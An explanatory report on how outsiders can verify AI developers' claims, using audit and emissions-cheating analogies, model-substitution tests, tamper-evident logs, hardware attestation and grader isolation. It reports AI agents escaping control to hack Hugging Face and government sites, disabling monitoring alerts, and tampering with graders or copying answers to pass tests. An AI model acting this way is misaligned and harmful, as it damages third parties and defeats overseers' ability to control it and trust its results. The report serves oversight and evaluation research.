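Wirecard was a German payments company worth €24.6 billion when it joined the country's main share index in September 2018, according to Fortune (2020). It claimed to hold large sums in trust accounts in Asia. The audit firm EY approved its financial statements for nearly a decade.

Between 2016 and 2018, EY did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money, whether it was there. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee, people with first-hand knowledge told the Financial Times (carried in The Irish Times as *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*). OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had such an account there (Fortune, 2020).

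The trustee, Shan Rajaratnam, nearly exposed the fraud. In March 2016 he gave a statement that contradicted Wirecard's story, because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate. Wirecard's managers hurried to find an explanation, and he then confirmed to EY that he held the cash, according to The Irish Times (2023). EY had accepted a correction from the same source that gave it the contradictory evidence. A letter to the bank would have settled the question, though EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws in its defence.

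In 2019 Wirecard said that the money had moved to the Philippines. This time its auditor, EY, asked the Bank of the Philippine Islands about documents showing over €800 million there, according to Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* (2020). Philstar (2020) reported that this bank and a second one, BDO Unibank, told EY that the account numbers did not match any of their accounts. EY refused to sign Wirecard's 2019 accounts, €1.9 billion was missing, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

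The trustee was formally an outside source, but he was close enough to Wirecard's managers for them to get a second answer from him, so he gave EY little protection. An AI evaluator would have a similar problem if she checked a developer's claims with a contractor the developer had hired and could replace.

### The car that recognised a test

Sometimes no outside record exists, and the evaluator has to make her own measurements. Carmakers in the United States had to show that their cars met emission limits in a laboratory test, where the car stands on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised this schedule by monitoring the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official notice of violation quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software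 switched on the full pollution controls only when these readings matched a test.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, and a team from West Virginia University caught Volkswagen cheating without looking for it. The ICCT later explained that it had wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It hired the university team, which fitted three diesel cars with portable equipment in 2013 and drove them on five routes in California. The team also drove one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State.

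Two of the three cars also took the official laboratory test. The road results come from the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* WVU Today (2015) identifies the two high-emitting cars as Volkswagens. The US limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
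| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | Not tested | At or below the limit, but about 10 times the limit on hilly rural roads |

The first car therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the discrepancy, because the car would have passed them all.

The measurements could not show why the discrepancy existed. The team submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the university's research centre, Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the software, which US law calls a defeat device, until 3 September 2015. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that they admitted it after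 regulators had demanded an explanation. The first notice of violation covered about 482,000 cars.

On 25 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency began testing every 2015 and 2016 diesel car on the US market with new procedures designed to detect defeat devices. The tests led directly to a second notice of violation in November, covering larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models, according to the announcement reprinted on ScienceBlog. The California Air Resources Board (2015) had told all manufacturers that the tests were coming, but the warning was little help to Volkswagen because the cars were already on the road.

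### Testing an AI model as a customer

The nearest equivalent for AI is for a tester to buy access to a model as any other customer would. She sees the released product with its ordinary safeguards, and the company has no special reason to treat her questions differently from other customers' questions. She can then compare her results with the system card.

If a system card reports that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with a certain kind of attack, a tester who sends 500 similar requests would expect about five to get through. If 20 do, luck is a poor explanation, since it would produce a result that high less than once in a million such tests. But the company may have used requests that were easier to refuse, or changed the safeguards since its own test. Like the university team, the tester has found a discrepancy and still needs somebody to explain it.

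A change detected from outside can be hard to explain. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June whether each of 500 numbers was prime. They reported in the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that its accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March model had almost always answered yes and the June model almost always no, so neither result showed much ability to recognise primes. The test had correctly detected a change, but the change was mostly in the model's default answer.

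Testing an AI model through a customer account also gives an evaluator less independence than testing a car she has bought. After selling a car, the manufacturer cannot watch every trip or take the car back when the driver attaches a measuring device. An AI model usually stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can see every question, change the model overnight or close the account. The developer may also recognise a well-known evaluator from her payment details or from the benchmark questions she sends. Models whose weights anyone can download are more like the car, because the evaluator runs her own copy. A model may also detect a test, much as the Volkswagens did, even if its developer did nothing to help it.

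Ordinary accounts are therefore good for checking what a product does for its users, including whether a safeguard fails in practice. They show little about what the model could do without the safeguards, which the company can switch off for itself and for selected evaluators.

### When the rules forbid the test

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards or extract information about how a model works. Testing a safeguard requires trying to get around it, so a tester may lose her account and may also worry about a lawsuit. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the federal hacking law, but this doesn't prevent a company from suing or closing the account.

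*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. A voluntary promise would help, but the developer could interpret "good faith" to suit itself. A law with an outside body to settle disputes would protect researchers better.

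Companies have difficulty telling researchers from criminals, because both may type the same thing when they try to break a safeguard. It would be better for a university or another outside body to vet the researchers and keep their names than for researchers to register with the company. Registration is easier, but the company would then know which accounts belong to evaluators, and it could give them a more careful version of the model or watch what they are finding. With outside vetting, a company that flagged an account for dangerous requests could ask the outside body whether the user was one of its researchers. The company would then learn a tester's identity only after she had done some of her work.

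### Records held by somebody else

Banks keep records of their clients' money for their own purposes, and cloud companies record their customers' computing use because they bill for it. If a developer rents its computers, an evaluator could use auditors' bank confirmation procedure almost unchanged, asking the cloud company to fill in how many processors the developer used and when. The developer would have to authorise the reply, as audited companies authorise their banks' replies.

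A cloud company's billing records could expose an undisclosed training run. If the developer's list of runs accounts for 70% of the computing it rented, the other 30% needs an explanation, though much of it may have gone to serving customers. Billing records don't show what a model learned or how it behaved in a test, and developers that own their data centres keep these records themselves. Some cloud companies have also invested heavily in the developers they serve. Under the auditing standard, an evaluator should take that into account, though it is no reason to assume the companies would lie.

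The victims of an AI system's misbehaviour hold another kind of record. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they left traces on servers that OpenAI did not own. OpenAI could not have removed those traces, and Hugging Face had a strong reason to study them.

### Who knew about the intrusions, and when

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face held the evidence on its own systems, and OpenAI held the rest, including its agents' messages to one another. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later.

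Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this the next day. That was ten days after the attack began, and the victim's evidence had prompted OpenAI to look at its own. Hugging Face could show that someone had broken in, but OpenAI's records were needed to tie the break-in to particular agents and to the test they were running. OpenAI later let outside investigators see some of these records.

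An earlier intrusion in Australia attracted less notice. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The Attorney General's office says OpenAI and third parties have identified similar incidents since the Hugging Face attack, some involving government databases of sensitive health information, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If the Australian case is one of these incidents, nobody had traced it to OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks later.

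California also alleges that in those weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' computers. No court has ruled on this. If the allegation is true, an outside organisation that noticed the earlier misuse and knew whom to call could have prevented the larger attack.

OpenAI has found other incidents itself. In late September it disclosed that a review of its models' behaviour had found its agents interacting in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI has also told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that these are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

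### Estimating what nobody reported

A count like this leaves out whatever the company missed or chose not to report. Outside reports could help estimate the gap, using a method from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch and mark some, return them, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose a company lists 80 intrusions, and outside organisations report ten intrusions to a regulator before seeing that list. Six of the ten are on the list, so the company found 60% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it found the same share of all incidents, the total is about 80 / 0.6 = 133, and about 53 are missing from its list.

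This would probably underestimate the total, because both sides are more likely to notice noisy attacks and miss quiet ones. It also works only if the outsiders found their incidents independently. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations, as it should, but a report that a victim files after hearing from OpenAI can't be used to check OpenAI's list.

Laws that require companies to report incidents have a related weakness, because the company usually decides whether something counts. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that injures nobody might still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.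 But a developer could easily persuade itself that this hadn't happened. Requiring victims to report would avoid relying on the developer's judgement, although victims do not always know that an AI agent was involved.

### What employees can bring out

A whistleblower can reveal things that leave no trace outside the company, such as a failed test on an unreleased model or a manager's decision to ignore it. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most severe safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protections have also covered breaches of its AI Act. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General asked anyone with information about OpenAI's incidents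 or similar ones to contact investigators.

An employee's account still needs checking, because she may have seen only part of a project or have a quarrel with her manager. Auditors would treat her recollection as inquiry, which is weak evidence by itself, and would give more weight to an original document from her. Any documents she provides are still only a selection, though not one the company made. Her account is often most useful for helping an investigator decide which records to demand.

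Legal protection for whistleblowers also has gaps. SB 53 covers employees with particular responsibilities, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may fall outside it. A law that protects reports to a state official may also not protect disclosures to an evaluator. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been in contact with outside safety organisations, and an employee in their position could not safely assume that a whistleblower law covered such conversations.

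### Powers to compel

A regulator with legal powers can demand evidence rather than wait for a leak. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the documentation the Act requires and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the order and set a deadline.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if documents have not settled whether the provider complies, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Office can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses either kind of demand, or gives misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is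 higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act would let a public body choose the evaluator and the questions, which voluntary agreements rarely do. Whether it covers unreleased models is doubtful, because the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. That exemption may apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents that carried it out were running on experimental models.

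US authorities have relied on general powers over business. A senior Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official told Reuters on 30 September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, according to Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The FTC can compel documents and sworn written answers, but confirmation of the inquiry doesn't show which of these it has demanded. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, have also sought information from OpenAI about the attack. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

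California has used its powers most visibly. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. The *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public" (2026) quotes him calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

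According to the complaint, as reported by The Vanguard USA citing the trade publication CyberScoop, OpenAI answered the subpoena with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so. It told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

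If Bonta's description is accurate, even a state with subpoena power spent weeks getting material that the company had mostly released already by choice. A lawsuit gives him stronger tools, since a judge can order a party to produce documents and make its staff testify under oath. But the process may take years, OpenAI can contest each demand, and a settlement could leave much of the evidence sealed.

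The fines may matter less than the evidence. California wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of people misled, and the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

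### The unreleased model

Outsiders cannot buy an account to test an unreleased model. Such a model usually leaves no evidence outside the company except a computing bill. The Hugging Face attack gave outsiders evidence about experimental models only because the agents had escaped. If a model had done something equally dangerous inside its test environment, Hugging Face would have had no evidence to find.

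This matters more as companies use their most capable models internally before release. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. An outsider could hardly have detected either incident.

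For such models, an outsider can sometimes establish that a training run took place, and can get some of the records from an employee or through a court order. But the company's own systems produced those records, and in the October incident the agents could interfere with their monitoring. If the monitoring system never logged an event, a subpoena for the log won't recover it.

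## Proving which system was tested and that records are unaltered

An evaluator who obtains a company's records, by agreement or by court order, still needs to establish whether the tested model, with its settings and safeguards, is the one in use. She also needs to know whether anyone could have changed the test record without leaving a trace.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and advertised a score of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, which Meta had not released. When the leaderboard's operator later tested the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd. Meta had also tested many private variants beforehand, but advertising the released model with an unreleased version's score would have misled readers even if Meta had tested only one variant.

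Two services can run identical weights and still be different systems. One may add hidden instructions to every conversation (a *system prompt*), filter some answers, or use a different *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. If a report names only the model, readers can't tell which of these applied to the system tested.

### Comparing models by their answers

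An outsider who can only send questions to a model can compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. They sent the same prompts to both sources many times, took pairs of answers to the same prompt, and counted the positions where both answers had the same token. If the two models are the same, answers from different sources should match as often as answers from one source. The test therefore calculates:

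average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

If two answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and two from different sources match in 9, the result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether 6 is large, the researchers repeatedly drew both samples from the reference and counted how often the result was at least that high by chance.

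A test's *power* is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the median power was 77.4% against changes such as compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test always detected a swap between unrelated models, but detected swaps within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at less than $1 per check, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, only one or two false alarms would be expected. A real difference still doesn't prove cheating, since a programming error can also change the answers.

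A dishonest provider can hide a model swap by making it for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of a compressed version. The power of the same test fell to about 5%, no higher than its false alarm rate.

Honest providers also differ from one another. Cai and colleagues set several services to always choose the most likely token, which should make a model's answers repeatable. Across 100 questions, no service's answers exactly matched those of a local copy of the model. A test strict enough to catch every model swap would also flag many honest providers.

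*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish honest variation from substitution. It uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to shift these scores together, so the method adjusts for one overall temperature. It then counts the answers that remain highly surprising, which are more likely to come from another model. On 26 services that the researchers took to be honest, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute answered 10% of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Two older tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, had no power to detect substitution when the researchers calibrated them to tolerate the same honest variation.

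API-TAIL did worst in the setting where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, at the same size. It detected the substitution 69% of the time when one provider served the old model and never when the developer served it. This is discouraging for evaluation, because a company that tests one checkpoint and releases another is also substituting a closely related model.

API-TAIL also needs the claimed model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only a service they trust to run the genuine model. They repeatedly ask each service to pick a letter, a number or a colour. Each model picks some answers more often than others, so the pattern of picks works as a fingerprint. Using five questions and 250 requests, at an estimated cost of under five cents, they detected most of the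 complete swaps among 16 models. But a changed system prompt can also alter the picks, so a different pattern doesn't prove that the model was swapped.

A provider can defeat any of these methods if it recognises the test questions and sends them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that specially constructed questions make this easier. For example, most customers would not send "Pick a colour" 50 times in an hour, so a provider could recognise those requests as a test.

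For a model that only its developer runs, the trusted copy is the hardest thing to find. An evaluator can create her own reference by recording the model's answers during testing, then ask the same questions after release. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to do this continuously, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only a model's text. If the answers differ, the developer needs to explain why. If they match, she has some evidence that the product is what she tested. But as *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes, detecting a change from a baseline does not establish which model produced the baseline.

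### From ordinary logs to witnessed records

Evaluators need different tools to show that nobody has altered a record. An ordinary log kept by the company protects against a misbehaving model if the model cannot write to it, but the company's administrators and the cloud company that hosts the log can still edit it.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short code, calculated from a file of any size, that can show whether the file has changed. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. If a company gives an evaluator the hash of its model's weights before a test, anyone who later sees the file can use the hash to check that it hasn't changed. But if only the company has the hash, it can change the file and recalculate the hash.

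A *digital signature* identifies who signed a record. The signer has a private key that only she can use, and publishes a matching public key that lets anyone check her signatures. A company that signs a test record and gives it to an evaluator can't later deny having produced the record. However, the company can still sign an altered version for somebody else or backdate a record.

A *hash tree* lets an outsider check that thousands of a company's records are unaltered by keeping a single code. Suppose a company runs four tests of 100 dangerous requests each, and the model refuses 97, 98, 61 and 96. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses a toy version. The hash of a record is the last two digits of 37 times the number of refusals. The combined hash of two hashes is the last two digits of three times the first plus seven times the second.

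The four records have the hashes 89, 26, 57 and 52. The first pair combines to 49 (3 × 89 + 7 × 26 = 449) and the second to 35. Combining 49 and 35 gives 92, the *root* of the tree, and the company sends this to a regulator. A month later, it changes the embarrassing 61 to 95:

| | Original | Third record altered |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 97, 98, 61, 96 | 97, 98, 95, 96 |
| Hashes of the records | 89, 26, 57, 52 | 89, 26, 15, 52 |
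| Hashes of the pairs | 49, 35 | 49, 9 |
| Root | 92 | 10 |

The regulator recalculates the root, gets 10 instead of 92, and knows that something has changed. Because this example has only 100 possible roots, a cheat could find other records that also give 92. A common real hash has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which makes such a search infeasible.

The company can also prove that one record is genuine without showing the others. For the record 61, it gives the regulator that record, the hash of the fourth record (52) and the hash of the first pair (49). The regulator hashes the record to get 57, combines 57 with 52 to get 35, and combines 49 with 35 to get 92. In a tree of a million records, the proof takes about 20 hashes. Anyone could work out a score between 0 and 100 from its hash by trying every value, so the company should attach a long random number to each record before hashing it.

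The root is useful only once someone outside the company has a copy. An outsider who keeps one is called a *witness*, and several witnesses are better than one because they can compare their copies to check whether the company sent them different roots. Ghanem and Al-Bander point to the public logs of the certificates that identify websites, which already work this way.

A witnessed root prevents changes only after the witness receives it. If the company sends a root every night, it can edit each day's records until then. It can also invent a record and add it to the tree. Wirecard, for example, could have put its false bank documents in a hash tree, which would have protected them from later changes without revealing that they were false.

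### A processor that vouches for its software

To rule out invented records, an evaluator needs evidence about the computer that produced them. *Hardware attestation* provides this through an *enclave*, a protected area where a processor encrypts the data it is working on. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. As the machine starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes with this key. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. She also sends a fresh random number that must appear in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

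A signed hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. To learn that, the evaluator needs the source code and a way to rebuild the same program from it. If her rebuilt copy has the same hash, she knows what the enclave is running. She can then run her test in the enclave, which can sign the result with a key that only this software can use.

| Method | What it makes detectable | Who could still cheat |
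|---|---|---|
| Operator's log | Changes by a model that has no access to the log | The company and its hosting provider |
| Hash held by an outsider | Later changes to one file | Whoever created the file |
| Signed record | Changes by anyone without the key | The key's holder, who can sign another version |
| Hash tree with a witnessed root | Later changes to any record | Whoever wrote the records, before sending the root |
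| Attested hardware | Records that the approved software did not produce | The hardware maker, or an attacker who breaks the chip's protection or finds a flaw in the approved software |

### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot test in which Google kept its model's weights and some of its code secret from the evaluators, and the evaluators kept their questions and the model's answers secret from Google. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains the problem this addressed. An evaluator who sends questions to a company's model reveals them to the company, which may train on them, even by accident. If the company gives the evaluator the weights instead, it risks losing a very expensive secret.

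The procedure uses PySyft, software from a non-profit called OpenMined. Trask and colleagues describe it in seven steps:

1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares her questions and the code that analyses the answers.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. This party can switch the machine off but gets no other special power over it.
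3. Both ask the machine for the signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can give the other a dummy model or dummy questions to practise on.
5. Both upload their real files and code to the enclave in encrypted form.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with the secret passages blacked out. Another program checks that the hidden passages use only approved operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, which cannot send data out.
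7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whomever they agreed on.

The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on an Nvidia H100 processor alongside an Intel chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. These questions covered dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute tested the model with its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The partners have not published scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure and not about Gemini's safety.

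According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried a similar procedure with public material in 2024. They used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download. Trask and colleagues say the test had five questions. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect secrets that both sides cared about.

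The procedure would make it much harder for a company to rehearse a test and register only the attempts it expects to pass. It would also stop a company from recognising an evaluator's questions and answering them with a better model, provided the approved code does not do this itself.

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Rewriting Gemini's software in open-source parts would have taken too much work, so some of the code was neither inspected nor covered by the automatic check, which AVERI knowingly accepted. Outsiders could not exactly rebuild part of the operating system. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and the other partners, disclose all three problems.

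These problems are more serious in combination. An enclave protects its users from a cloud company that might spy on them or run the wrong program. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model under test. The enclave was therefore useful mainly to an evaluator who did not fully trust Google, but that evaluator still had to rely on Google's uninspected code and on its verification service. A test in another company's cloud, with an independent verifier, would provide considerably stronger evidence.

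### Attested audits, mathematical proofs and their costs

The pilot used attestation mainly to keep secrets. Researchers have also used it to run benchmarks whose results outsiders can verify. An attested audit can produce a signed statement that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. If the company's public service also runs in attested hardware, a customer can check that the service has loaded a model with the same hash. This check would have exposed the Llama 4 swap at once, without any statistics.

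Protected hardware slows a model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model (8 billion parameters) on a single H100 with and without the protection. When 64 requests arrived together, output fell by 2.9%, from 971 tokens per second to 943. With one request at a time, output fell by 15% and the first token took 9% longer to appear. Commercial services handle many requests at once, so the smaller loss is more relevant. The largest models need many chips working together, however, so these figures may not apply to them. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacle in practice was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

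Agents are harder to audit this way because they take actions as well as answer questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose running the agent's code in an enclave, signing every use of a tool, and putting the records in a witnessed hash tree. An auditor would check the attestation, the signatures, each record's place in the tree, and whether the tree's later roots were consistent with earlier ones. Her work grows in proportion to the number of records she relies on.

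A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip maker. The company publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights. When it runs the model, it also generates a mathematical proof that those weights produced the given answer from the given question. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights, and faking one would require breaking the underlying mathematics.

The proof has to account for every calculation. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications to write one token, and an evaluation may involve millions of tokens. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead for large language models as substantial. Attested hardware is therefore more practical for a full safety evaluation. Zero-knowledge proofs could still be useful for spot checks. The company would first have to commit to the weights and all the answers. After the test, an evaluator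 would pick a few answers at random and ask the company to prove them.

### What an authentic record can leave out

Even the best attestation covers only what one machine did. A company can attest an evaluation of one model while running a more dangerous model on another machine, and the signed record will not show it. To find undeclared models, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as computing bills or staff interviews.

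The evidence also goes out of date when a company changes its model, system prompt or filters, which may happen the day after the test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new hash for the weights, system prompt or filters would be a convenient trigger.

A bad test is still bad if a processor signs the result. If the Stanford and Berkeley researchers had run their prime-number test on GPT-4 in an enclave, nobody could have forged the result, but it would have been just as misleading.

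The user also has to trust the hardware makers, who keep the lowest layers of a chip's software secret. Anyone who obtained a chip's secret keys could also forge its reports. Trask and colleagues argue that this secret software is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't use it to target one evaluator. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* is more cautious about a similar system, and makes its guarantee subject to known weaknesses in current hardware. Google also designs its own AI chips. If it ran a double-blind test on those, it would own the model, the cloud and the chip, and could cheat without another company's help.

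Perhaps the easiest gap to overlook is an authentic record that covers only part of its subject. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example from a company that collects and hashes web pages so that others can verify them later. It had observed 3,413 addresses 4,734 times, using a program that stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes. It had to exclude 82 addresses because the program might have read only part of the page, and 74 of those had returned exactly that many bytes. The hash of a page cut off this way is correct only for the first eight megabytes, and signing it, having it witnessed or calculating it in an enclave would not change that.

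The same thing can easily happen in an AI evaluation, even if nobody intends it. If a harness saves only the first eight megabytes of each transcript and an agent attacks another company's server in the ninth, the record will be authentic but won't include the attack.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what its makers left out and why. If a record lacks this statement, a reader should not draw conclusions from it about anything beyond what it contains. The company could make a false statement, but an evaluator can test it against something the company doesn't control, such as a cloud provider's bills.

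## Keeping the grader out of the tested agent's reach

An authentic, complete record can still contain a false score if the system under test changed the grading. A model that only answers questions has little chance to do this, because it returns text that a separate program compares with a reference answer. An *agent* can also use tools to run commands, write programs and edit files, and in many tests the grading program is one of the files it can edit.

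Coding tests make it hard to keep the grader out of the agent's reach. To check whether an agent has fixed a program, the grader usually has to run that program, including the code the agent wrote. That code runs after the agent has stopped, and it could falsely report that every test passed. *Evaluator isolation* means keeping the grading code, reference answers and logs where the system under test can't read or change them.

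### Three ways to get an undeserved pass

Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts customer records by date. The agent could alter the grader so that any program passes. It could read the expected output and write a program that prints it. Or, if the grader checks only the first and last records, the agent could write a program that puts those two in place and leaves the rest unsorted. Isolating the grader and the expected output from the agent prevents the first two but not the third, because in the third the grader runs as its author wrote it.

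Agents have done all of these. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, cites METR's observation that models had changed scoring code and obtained the answers used to check their work. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose makers claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's history, which the test environment still contained.

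Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up CAISI's findings, define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how it works in practice. This counts as cheating whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way.

### Locking the grader, the test data or both

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents interfere with grading and which protections stop them. Each agent had to improve a small machine-learning system at one of three tasks: predicting credit risk from a table, classifying images, or deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. It worked in a fresh folder with a training script, a grading script and the data, including test data it was not supposed to use for training. The agents ran on two small open models, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and a version of Qwen (7 billion).

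In the first condition, the agent could edit everything. In the second, a clean copy of the grading script, kept outside the folder, calculated the score, so edits to the agent's copy had no effect. In the third, the training script could not open the test data, but the agent could still edit the grading script. The fourth condition used both protections.

To detect interference, the researchers checked the grading script's hash for changes, logged file access to see whether the training script had opened test data, and compared the reported score with one from a trusted copy of the grader. If the scores differed but nothing else looked wrong, they recorded the run as inconclusive.

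A scripted attacker tried both kinds of interference in every run to show what each lock could stop. Ordinary agents were told only to improve the score.

| Condition | Scripted tampering that succeeded | Scripted use of test data that succeeded | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything editable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Grader locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data locked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
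| Both locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each lock stopped one kind of interference but not the other. Ordinary agents tried to tamper in about half of their runs, but the log showed no case of them opening the test data during training. The log could miss files opened by other programs that the training script started.

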